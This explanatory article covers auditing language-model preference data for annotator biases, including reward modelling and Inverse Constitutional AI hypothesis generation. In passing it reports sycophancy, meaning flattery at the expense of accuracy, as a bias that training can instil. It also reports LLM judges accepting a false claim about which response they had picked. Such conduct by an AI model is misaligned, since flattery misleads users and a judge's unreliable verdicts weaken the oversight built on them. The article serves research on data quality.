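# Auditing preference data for hidden annotator biases with natural-language hypotheses

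## What preference labels record and why their biases are hidden

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator chose. The annotator is a person or, in some datasets, another AI system. Companies that build language models collect thousands of these labels and train their models to produce the kind of response annotators choose. Because the labels omit the annotators' reasons, a large set of them can reward padding, false confidence or flattery that nobody asked for, and the developer may notice only when these appear in the finished model's responses.

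Auditing preference data means finding out which features of responses the annotators favored or penalized. In recent work, software proposes one-sentence hypotheses about these features, such as "prefers the more confident response", and tests them against the data.

### One comparison

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reproduces a comparison from an experiment with fifty paid annotators. The prompt asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The annotator chose Response A, which opened with a compliment on the question and a note that several explanations were possible, then traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning sky and which people came to associate with the Devil. Response B was a single sentence stating that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun.

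A dataset would keep four things from this episode: the prompt, the two responses, and a label for which response won. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write these as (p, r_A, r_B, y), where y is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. Some interfaces collect more detail, such as a rating on a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice before training.

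### From labels to a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so developers first train it on example questions and answers until it replies as an assistant would. Next, they collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, usually a copy of the same language model modified to output a single score instead of text. Finally, the language model writes many answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

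The link between labels and scores is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Only the difference between scores matters, so the score has no fixed zero. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only the better of those on offer, and both may be wrong.

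Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, most often with direct preference optimization. A bias in the labels reaches the finished model either way.

### Why the label hides its reason

The chosen answer about Lucifer gave a better explanation than the rejected one. It was also more than twice as long (56 words against 26), more hedged, and kinder to the person asking. The label could reflect a preference for any of these qualities.

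Suppose a simplified reward model scores each response as a weighted sum of features, r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, with one feature for accuracy, one for length, one for compliments and so on. The chosen response's lead is then w₁Δf₁ + w₂Δf₂ + …, where Δf is the difference between the two responses on a feature. We can infer from a single label only that this sum is probably positive. If the responses match on a feature, its term is zero. Both Lucifer answers were plain prose, for example, so the choice between them gives no information about layout.

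Thousands of labels narrow down the weights only to the extent that the features vary separately. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest that reward models learn to favour long answers because length is correlated with comprehensiveness in the training data. When the two nearly always occur together, rewarding length fits the labels about as well as rewarding comprehensiveness, so the model may learn either. Movva and colleagues add that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the annotators' choices.

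Asking annotators for their reasons may not reveal their biases. Wu describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. Subjects preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position when asked why. Wu ran a related test on preference labels. On a fifth of trials, the page that asked annotators to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Annotators failed to detect 91% of 200 such swaps. The annotator who had preferred the longer answer about Lucifer then praised the one-sentence answer as "specific and accurate".

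That result is more relevant to the reasons people gave than to their choices. Participants could not compare the options side by side on the justification page, some of their reasons still reflected the original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swap. But the reasons they gave for swapped choices matched those for unswapped choices in length and timing, so someone reading the file could not have told them apart.

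Some datasets include written reasons for preferences, but these are short. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives a justification for each preference, averaging 215 characters. A keyword count found words about length or detail in 31.2% of the justifications, which is a lower bound because the method misses reasons put in other words. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) instead estimates where annotators looked as they read. In one example, an annotator chose the more helpful of two suggestions for flavouring beef patties. The losing response proposed a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The winning response included a remark about mayonnaise serving as a weapon, and the annotator's attention was concentrated on that phrase. Gaze shows what caught the annotator's eye, but not whether the odd remark helped the response or only slowed the reader.

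Annotators do not always make the same choice twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the researchers distrusted the weak preferences enough to test models only on the "much better" judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's condition also changes during a session and systematically shifts their labels.

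Using AI annotators does not remove the problem. Wu also tested fifteen LLM judges, which are language models asked to pick the better of two responses, by telling each one that it had picked the response it rejected. Most objected when their earlier reasoning was still visible to them. When the models had given only a choice without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, although six of the fifteen still rejected it almost every time.

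The usual quality check also fails to expose faulty labels. Developers judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the chosen response higher. Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a known dataset and retrained the model. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, too little to raise concern. Swapping half of them made the labels pure noise, but the model's scores were still far from random, and their correlation with response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Accuracy is even less useful for detecting annotator bias. If the held-out labels come from the same annotators, they share the same bias, so learning that bias raises the reward model's accuracy.

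### Criterion, taste and bias

Suppose an audit finds that annotators favour longer answers. Whether that is a fault depends on what the labels were for.

The intended criterion is whatever the people commissioning the labels want them to measure, and some write it down. For the human comparisons in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), the instructions put correctness first and let annotators consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Under those instructions, preferring a long wrong answer to a short correct one is an error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead asked for overall preference, so favoring longer responses would not have violated its instructions.

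Taste covers differences on which reasonable people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Annotators clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, and more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and neither length is a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal worth keeping.

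A bias is a systematic tendency to favour or penalise a feature when the criterion does not call for it and the developer would not want a model to learn to do so. A standard example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Lambert observes that people often don't think to include it in the criteria they give annotators. A consistent direction distinguishes a bias from ordinary carelessness, though carelessness can have a direction too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets was systematically skewed in one direction, and that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

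An auditor cannot tell from the data alone which of these classes a finding belongs to. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training comparisons and found that when only one of the two responses used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. If the guidelines asked for answers that are easy to scan, the annotators were following the criterion. They may instead have simply liked lists, a taste that a developer could accept or leave to users' personal settings. Or they may have taken a list as a sign of care and stopped reading, which is a bias. Collecting several labels on the same pair helps a little, because a split among annotators points towards taste, but annotators who all agree may share a bias. Lambert cites the philosophical rule that no "ought" follows from an "is", which here means that someone has to supply the standard from outside the data.

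### Ways of looking for a bias

Reading examples by hand is the oldest method and the least restricted, since a reader can notice something nobody thought to look for. Wu mentions that manual inspection uncovered a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the winner in nearly half of all examples. Zhang and colleagues also read by hand, using 100 examples from each dataset to build their classification of disagreements. When three of them classified new examples separately, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so careful readers differ over why people preferred what they did. Readers also miss small effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. In a sample of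 100 such pairs, chance alone moves the percentage by about five points either way. Telling 54.4% from an even split with any confidence takes roughly 500 pairs, and few people will read that many pairs of long answers with one question in mind.

A program can solve the problem of scale by measuring features chosen in advance, such as word count or the presence of lists, in every response and comparing preferred responses with rejected ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. However, this method misses any bias that nobody thought to list. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) note in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that earlier checks on existing datasets mostly covered features that are easy to compute, most often length. Simple correlations also mix the effects of different features. For example, if responses with lists tend to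 be longer, the measured effect of lists includes part of the effect of length.

Researchers don't have to list hypotheses in advance if software proposes them. Findeis and colleagues show a language model a pair of responses and the annotator's choice, ask for a rule that would explain the choice, and keep the rules that help predict other choices. Movva and colleagues first find recurring differences between paired responses without using the labels, then have a language model describe each difference. Both methods can find preferences that researchers would not have thought to measure, but they can also miss preferences that are hard to describe briefly. A fluent description may also fit the examples it was based on and few others. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of rules can explain the same labels, and Movva and colleagues call their descriptions only a starting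 point for looking at the data.

An audit therefore combines the methods. The auditor first removes faulty records and checks on which features the paired responses differ often enough for the labels to be informative. Software then proposes hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, a language model marks which response in each pair shows the named feature more, without judging which is better, and a statistical model estimates whether that mark predicts the annotators' choice after controlling for length and other measured differences. A feature can predict the choice without causing it, so the auditor next edits responses to produce two versions that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature, and checks whether the preference changes with it. People then compare the result with the intended criterion and decide whether the preference reflects that criterion, a taste or a bias. If it is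 a bias, they correct the data by relabelling, removing or adding comparisons, then retrain to see whether the correction worked.

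## Checking what a dataset can reveal before testing it

An audit can find only the preferences that annotators had a chance to express. Movva and colleagues make this precise by splitting the making of a preference dataset into steps. Someone writes a prompt, language models usually write the responses, and an annotator chooses between them. The probability of a record (p, r_A, r_B, y) is then a product of three factors:

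Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

The prompt distribution, Pr(p), describes how often each prompt appears. The response distribution, Pr(r_A, r_B | p), describes which pairs of responses a prompt receives. The label distribution, Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p), gives the chance that an annotator shown the prompt and both responses chooses A.

A measurable preference is a feature on which paired responses differ often enough for the labels to provide evidence about it. An auditor can identify one from the prompts and responses alone, before annotators have made any choices. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response the annotators chose, so finding one requires the labels.

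Suppose an auditor suspects that annotators favour confident responses, but the two responses in every pair are equally confident. The term for confidence in the weighted sum is then always zero, as it was for layout in the Lucifer example, so the labels contain no evidence about this preference. Neither more pairs of the same kind nor a better statistical method would help.

Most features vary at least a little, but that may not be enough to test them. If confidence differs in 1% of 10,000 pairs, only 100 pairs inform the estimate, too few to detect a small preference reliably. Movva and colleagues therefore report each feature's prevalence and, when comparing datasets, leave out any feature that occurs in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs. Overlap with other features also reduces the available information. If differences in confidence have a correlation of 0.9 with differences in length,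 separating the two leaves roughly 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the information that the same number of pairs would otherwise give about confidence.

### Two datasets that measure different things

PRISM and Community Alignment are public datasets meant to capture people's differing values. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations with 21 language models for PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Up to four models independently answered each opening prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment from 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). At the start of each conversation, the researchers had a model write three responses together, with instructions to make their values diverse, and added an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model.

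Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that a later section explains, to look for recurring differences between paired responses in each dataset. PRISM's pairs differ mainly in tone, style and refusal. On abortion or religion, for instance, one response gives substantive information and the other declines to answer. Community Alignment's pairs have a fairly consistent style and differ in content, such as whether they raise environmental issues, or whether they offer practical steps rather than advice about mindset. PRISM is therefore better for testing whether annotators penalize evasive responses, and Community Alignment is better for testing which kinds of advice they like.

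Movva and colleagues say that both sets of annotators were told to start conversations guided by their values, and they attribute the contrast to how the responses were generated. But that instruction applied to only part of PRISM, where participants chose among three kinds of conversation. Only 30.7% of the conversations were values-guided, and the rest were about controversial subjects or anything at all. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer so that length would not drive the ratings, while Community Alignment supplied some of the opening prompts. The method of generating responses probably matters most, but this comparison cannot isolate its effect.

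Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's opening prompts and prepared three sets of responses: the originals from 21 models, independent samples from one Llama model, and responses that the same Llama model wrote together when asked for diverse values. An LLM rater (a language model asked which of two responses shows a named feature more) then labelled the pairs by a fixed value, such as traditional over secular, so the researchers knew which preference the labels expressed. They trained models on each set and used the same rater to check whether the models had moved towards that value.

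Models fine-tuned on independently sampled responses beat their untrained versions only about as often as chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses won roughly 70–90% of the time. The rater agreed with hand labels on only 85.8% of test comparisons for traditional against secular values, but it labelled all three sets, so its errors probably don't explain the gap.

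Independent sampling fails here because models tend to give similar answers. When models responded to each of a set of everyday prompts four times independently, at least one of the four responses reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

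Before paying for labels, an auditor can check whether the responses differ enough to reveal a suspected bias. If the auditor suspects that annotators prefer confident responses, an LLM rater can mark which response in each of a few hundred pairs is more confident, and the auditor counts how often it finds a difference. If it rarely finds one, the auditor can fix this by generating new responses that vary in confidence.

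However, forcing variation can distort what the labels mean. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, with length held constant. Annotators were probably penalizing irrelevance. In one example, someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response urged them to rent or buy second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Expressed preferences are choices among particular responses to particular prompts, so this result is weak evidence of how annotators would judge sustainability advice that someone had asked for.

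### Preparing the data

Movva and colleagues begin by deleting records with empty prompts or responses. They also remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, and keep the doubtful cases. (One step in their appendix describes removing the subjective questions instead, which contradicts the main text and appears to be a slip.) When a question has a right answer, correctness should decide the choice, and any feature that tends to accompany correct answers will look like an annotator preference. If the stronger of two models also uses more headings, an audit that skips this step may find an apparent preference for headings. The removed questions are still worth keeping in a separate file because they can show whether annotators choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, which subjective questions cannot show.

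The order of the two responses matters both when annotators see them and when the auditor analyses them. If a file always lists the chosen response first, y equals 1 in every row and a statistical model can predict the label without looking at the responses. Randomly swapping A and B, and changing the label to match, fixes this. It also stops an LLM rater's bias towards the first response from consistently favouring either the chosen or the rejected responses.

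Swapping the response columns after annotation cannot undo a position bias from the original display, because each label moves with its response. Suppose annotators don't care about confidence but choose the left-hand response 55% of the time, and the more confident response appeared on the left in 80% of pairs. The more confident response will win 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53% of the time, and swapping the columns will not change that figure. Only random placement on the annotator's screen prevents this false preference. If placement was not random, the auditor needs a record of each response's original position to control for it.

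The two responses in a tied pair can differ even though neither was preferred. Movva and colleagues therefore use ties to discover measurable preferences but leave them out when estimating expressed ones. Leaving them out can make a weak preference look stronger. Suppose the more confident response wins 240 comparisons, loses 160 and ties 600. Its win rate is 60% among decided pairs, but 54% if each tie counts as half a win. An audit should report the share of ties alongside the win rate.

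A verdict that both responses are bad needs similar care. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* is a version of the votes from LMArena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. It codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and a "both bad" verdict as 0. Using those numbers as preference labels would count each "both bad" verdict as a win for one of the responses.

The auditor should also set aside a test set before any person or program proposes a hypothesis. If 100 worthless hypotheses, each equally likely to point to the chosen or the rejected response, are checked on the same 400 pairs, the highest-scoring one will typically appear to predict the choice about 56% of the time. On new pairs, its accuracy will fall back to 50%. An auditor who searches and tests on the same pairs will report that hypothesis as a finding. Stricter significance thresholds help when the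 number of hypotheses is known, but they cannot account for ideas that someone looked at and dropped without recording them.

Splitting a preference dataset by row often puts the same responses in both the search and test parts, so a hypothesis that fits a few memorable responses could pass the test. A prompt with four responses yields up to six pairs, and each response can appear in three of them. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts. Keeping all records from a prompt or conversation in the same part avoids this overlap. To claim that a finding extends to new annotators, the auditor must also test it on people whose labels were not used in the search.

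In long conversations, later response pairs also depend on earlier ratings. After the first turn in PRISM, both responses come from the model the participant rated highest. If participants favour confident models at the start, later pairs may contain two confident responses, which would make the preference seem to fade. Using only first turns, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiment, avoids this problem.

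The file should also keep a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator. Labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so a thousand labels from one annotator are weaker evidence than one label from each of a thousand people. If each annotator supplies n labels with correlation ρ among them, the equivalent number of independent labels is the total number of labels divided by the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

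Zhang and colleagues list 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, or about 1,473 per person. To illustrate, if each annotator labeled the same number of comparisons and labels from the same annotator had a correlation of 0.01, the dataset would carry as much information as about 10,800 independent labels. Under the same assumptions, Community Alignment's comparisons, which come from 3,603 people, would carry as much as about 142,000. HH-RLHF does not identify who supplied each label, so an auditor cannot correct properly for this correlation and will overstate the certainty of any result. The auditor also cannot tell whether a preference is widespread or comes from a few prolific annotators.

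### What session and timing records add

Timestamps can expose choices made too quickly for careful reading. At 250 words a minute, two 400-word responses take more than three minutes to read. An annotator who submits the next label after ten seconds cannot have read both in full. A preference for lists that appears mainly in such rapid choices probably reflects how the responses looked. Long gaps are harder to interpret, because the annotator may have been reading closely or taking a break.

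With timestamps and identifiers, an auditor can also compare a person's choices early and late in a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes using this comparison to test the hypothesis that annotators under sustained distress come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper presents an audit design and a plan for a pilot study but reports no data, and the numbers in its calculations are illustrative.

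If annotators make a fraction f of their labels under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing a certain kind of response by δ, the overall probability moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. For example, with f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a 50% probability becomes 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will make the estimate of that 53% more precise, but won't bring it back to 50%.

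Shared working conditions may also make annotators' choices resemble each other, which reduces the amount of independent evidence. In the paper's example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much evidence as 48 independent people. The correlation makes the shift harder to estimate, but the shift would occur without it.

Few datasets record how annotators felt, so *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests indirect signs of strain: time since the session began, gaps between judgments, and the share of distressing prompts in an annotator's recent work. The hypothesis is more plausible if choices still vary with these measures after the auditor controls for topic, model version and guideline changes. Without annotator identifiers, an auditor can still look for sudden changes on particular dates and drift within particular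 topics.

Dates alone rarely show why preferences changed. LMArena (2025) released votes from 17 April to 25 July and compared those cast before and after a new interface launched on 27 May. A shift in preferences at that point could come from the interface, a change in the models on offer or different people voting. An auditor who pooled all the votes would miss the shift.

The case for strain is still indirect. Most public evidence of distress comes from people who moderate harmful content or label it for safety, and much less is known about people who compare responses. The planned pilot would not settle the question, because it would measure emotional language in the outputs of three versions of one open model without examining any annotator's choices over time. Testing whether a preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material requires records that companies have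 not released.

Some public data would support a more limited test of whether a person's choices drift over a sitting. LMSYS (2023) published 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, with votes, anonymized user identifiers and timestamps. But the voters were website visitors who could leave when they liked, so finding no drift among them would be weak evidence that paid annotators don't drift over long shifts.

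## Proposing hypotheses by asking a language model to explain choices

After cleaning the data and setting aside a test set, the auditor needs hypotheses. Findeis and colleagues developed a procedure called Inverse Constitutional AI, which generates them by asking a language model to explain the annotators' choices. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a language model uses it to judge responses. The inverse procedure infers a list of principles from existing judgments. These principles are hypotheses worded as instructions, such as "Select the response that is more polite".

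The idea has several precedents. Zhong and colleagues (2022, 2023) used language models to describe in words how one collection of texts differs from another. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, had a model propose hypotheses from labelled examples and revise them as it processed more. VibeCheck, by Dunlap and colleagues (2024), identifies qualities that distinguish one language model's answers from another's, such as formality, and uses them to predict which answers people prefer. Kostolansky (2024) independently proposed a method also called Inverse Constitutional AI, which forms clusters first and then writes principles for each one.

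### The objective

Let p_o be the original labels, c a constitution, and p_M(c) the labels that a language model M produces when it judges the same pairs by c. Findeis and colleagues look for

argmax_c agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

They want the list of at most n hypotheses that lets M reproduce the largest share of the original labels. Without the limit, a list could hold a separate rule for every pair. They mostly set n to 5. Searching every possible list would be infeasible, so the procedure scores each hypothesis separately and keeps the best ones. It can therefore miss a combination that would have worked better.

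### One comparison through the five steps

Suppose an auditor has 500 comparisons. In one, someone asks whether to text a former colleague for a job reference. Response A is "Yes. Text her today and ask directly." Response B is "You could, though it depends how well you knew her. An email may feel less abrupt." The annotator chose A.

In the first step, a language model sees the two responses and the choice, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer. It might suggest selecting the response that "avoids hedging", "is shorter" or "recommends texting a former colleague". By default, the model also gets a second prompt for each pair, with the claim that the annotator was looking for bad responses and an instruction to propose rules that name a bad quality. It might then suggest "ignores other options". The 500 comparisons yield thousands of candidate rules, many nearly identical.

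The second step groups the duplicates. An embedding model converts each candidate into a vector, a list of numbers, so that candidates with similar meanings get similar vectors. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into k clusters, with k set by the auditor in advance. It might put "avoids hedging" in a cluster with "sounds certain" and "ignores other options".

The third step keeps one candidate from each cluster at random, which can affect how the auditor sees a feature. For example, "avoids hedging" and "ignores other options" could be in the same cluster because they describe much the same feature, but only the second presents it as a fault.

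In the fourth step, an LLM rater goes through all 500 pairs without seeing the labels. For each pair and each surviving rule, it names the response the rule selects or answers that the rule doesn't apply. It handles several rules in one prompt to save money. In the reference example it picks A for avoiding hedging and A again for being shorter. Each pick counts as that rule's vote, and a program checks the votes against the annotators' choices. The totals might look like this:

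| Select the response that… | Pairs where it applies | Correct votes | Incorrect votes | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoids hedging | 300 | 180 | 120 | +60 |
| provides a numbered list | 60 | 44 | 16 | +28 |
| recommends texting a former colleague | 2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| is shorter | 480 | 210 | 270 | −60 |

The fifth step drops "is shorter", which is wrong more often than right, and any rule relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, including the one about texting. It then ranks the remaining rules by correct minus incorrect votes and returns the top n. An optional second round of clustering removes near-duplicates from the top of the list.

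With N pairs, the ranking score equals N × relevance × (2 × accuracy − 1), where relevance is the share of pairs to which a rule applies and accuracy is the share of those on which its vote is correct. The list rule is 73% accurate but applies to a fifth as many pairs as the hedging rule, so it ranks below the hedging rule, which is 60% accurate.

This ranking suits the goal of reproducing labels with a short list, but the full table of votes is more useful to an audit than the final constitution because it includes the rules that the ranking discards. For example, "is shorter" failed because annotators chose the longer response in 56% of the pairs where the rule applied, which is itself a finding. A strong bias in conversations with people in crisis would also be discarded if such conversations made up 3% of the data, because it could never pass the 10% threshold.

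### Whether the hypotheses explain the labels

To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues give it to an LLM judge, ask which response the rules favour, and compare the answers with the original labels. They also run the judge without a constitution, asking it simply for the better response. The main results, averaged over six runs, are:

| Labels | Judge | Agreement without constitution | Agreement with constitution |
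|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary rules | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Synthetic, conventional rules | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| Synthetic, conventional rules reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, original | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped, larger repeat | GPT-4o | 34% | 61% |

Each synthetic dataset has 30 pairs, ten for each of three known rules. One dataset uses arbitrary rules about cats and dogs, blue and green T-shirts, and lemon and raspberry ice cream. Another uses conventional rules favoring truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reverses the labels of that dataset.

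Findeis and colleagues describe one of their arbitrary rules as preferring green to blue, yet their best constitution recommends blue and reproduces 29 of the 30 labels. Ten of the pairs are about colour, so it could hardly match so many labels if those pairs favoured green. This was an unplanned check on the procedure, which probably found the rule in the data despite a description that reversed the colours. However, the arbitrary rules are far more obvious than most human biases, and the researchers tested each constitution on the same 30 pairs used to generate it.

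AlpacaEval is a harder test. It contains 648 pairs, each judged by four people, and the researchers used the majority choice as the label. In each run they built a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. With the original labels, the constitution slightly reduced GPT-4o's agreement with the labels. That result is weak evidence about the constitution, because GPT-4o already shares most of these annotators' preferences. Even if the constitution were a list of platitudes, GPT-4o could use its own judgment and score about 73%.

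Flipping every label removes that help, because GPT-4o's default preferences then match only 27% of the labels and it can do well only by using information from the constitution. The prompt includes an instruction to choose at random when no rule applies, so even a useless list could raise agreement towards 50%. Agreement reached 66%, and the rise above 50% is the evidence that the constitution holds information about the labels. In the larger repeat, with 324 pairs for building the constitution and 324 for testing it, agreement reached 61%.

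Even so, this result is weaker evidence about specific hypotheses than it first appears. Reversing each of GPT-4o's ordinary choices would match 72% of the flipped labels, more than the constitution did. A single instruction to pick the worse response might therefore account for most of the constitution's agreement with the flipped labels. Findeis and colleagues similarly suspect that a few contrary rules may push the judge into an "opposite persona" that also affects pairs the rules don't cover. The flipped test shows that the constitution captures the direction of the labels, but not that each rule names a feature the annotators responded to.

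The score also depends on the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39% with the same constitutions on the flipped labels. With one of the better constitutions, GPT-4o reached 70%, and two Claude models reached about 59% and 60%. A low score may mean that the judge did not follow an unattractive rule rather than that the rule was wrong.

Removing the fourth and fifth steps, so that the constitution is a random selection of untested candidates, lowered agreement from 87% to 52% on the arbitrary rules, from 84% to 31% on the reversed ones, and from 66% to 41% on flipped AlpacaEval. For an audit, this means that a language model's explanation of a single choice is a poor guide to the dataset until someone checks it against other choices.

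### Looking for biases in public datasets

Findeis and colleagues also used the first four steps to look for biases. They generated and tested 400 hypotheses on 500 pairs from PRISM and 500 from Chatbot Arena, then picked by hand those that seemed potentially problematic, including some that rarely applied. Finally, they had GPT-4o-mini vote on more than 13,000 pairs from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, repeats the main results. In this selection, each cell gives accuracy, with relevance in brackets, both rounded to whole percentages:

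| Select the response that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| contains redundant information | 45% (7%) | 40% (13%) | 35% (3%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| avoids acknowledging complexity of the issue | 28% (5%) | 38% (10%) | 37% (26%) |
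| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

An accuracy above 50% means that annotators tended to choose the response the rule selects. Numbered lists have the strongest effect in all three datasets, though these figures don't control for length.

In the first row, GPT-4o-mini was probably just picking the longer response when it labeled one "overly lengthy". It found such a response in 97% of PRISM pairs, even though the dataset's creators had told the models to stay within 50 words. When it found redundant information in a response, annotators in PRISM and Chatbot Arena usually chose the other one. Together, the two rows suggest that people liked longer answers but disliked repetitive ones. This is much less worrying than a preference for padding, which the wording of the first rule implies.

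Results about confidence depend just as much on how the hypothesis is worded. Chatbot Arena voters favoured responses with "a definitive stance without nuance" but rejected those that avoided acknowledging complexity, although the two descriptions sound alike. An auditor who tested only one would have missed this conflict. Findeis and colleagues suggest that voters may have rewarded firm answers because the models of the time hedged too much. The AlpacaEval figure of 59% comes from only about 70 pairs, where chance alone typically moves the result by about six points either way, so it doesn't establish a preference.

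Preferences also differ between datasets. PRISM annotators tended to prefer neutral responses, while Chatbot Arena voters tended to disfavor them. PRISM contains many conversations about controversial subjects, where neutrality may be more welcome, so differences in the prompts could explain this as much as differences in the annotators.

The search found no direct evidence of social or cultural bias, such as unequal treatment of minorities. Findeis and colleagues warn against treating this as reassuring. Such biases may affect few pairs and have other plausible explanations, and a procedure that favours broadly applicable rules will tend to miss them.

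The procedure can also describe one person or group, but its descriptions are unreliable when the sample is small. One run on 12 choices by a single Chatbot Arena user produced a rule about accurately reflecting the historical timeline of the Beatles. The constitutions for that user reproduced 93% of the choices, compared with 83% for GPT-4o alone. That is a gain of about one choice, measured on the same data used to generate the rules.

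### Choices that change what the procedure finds

The wording of the generation prompt determines which hypotheses can be tested. Findeis and colleagues used separate prompts for favourable and unfavourable rules, having noticed that GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled to produce both from one prompt. When they replaced these with one neutral prompt that asked for a single rule, agreement on the reversed synthetic labels fell from 84% to 63%, with large variation between runs. Agreement on the other datasets changed by five points or less. The unfavourable prompt is worth keeping for a bias audit, because a model that treats the annotator's choice as a good one will tend to explain it by its merits.

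A language model can't recover a reason that the pair of responses doesn't reveal, however it is prompted. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase in English. The preferred response is longer and asks what the two odd words mean. A model might well conclude that the annotator valued detail, but the annotator wrote that the first response was "a little snarky" and dismissive. Bell and colleagues therefore generate hypotheses from annotators' written reasons where a dataset has them. These reasons add information that the label lacks, though Wu's swapped-choice experiment is a reason to treat them as further hypotheses to test.

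If there are too few clusters, k-means groups unrelated rules together, and the random pick from each cluster discards good rules before anyone tests them. Having too many clusters leaves duplicates, and money is wasted when the rater votes on them. Findeis and colleagues prefer more clusters and remove the remaining duplicates at the end. Instead of fixing the number of clusters, Bell and colleagues merge rules whose embeddings pass a similarity threshold, then have a model summarize the five most central rules in each cluster.

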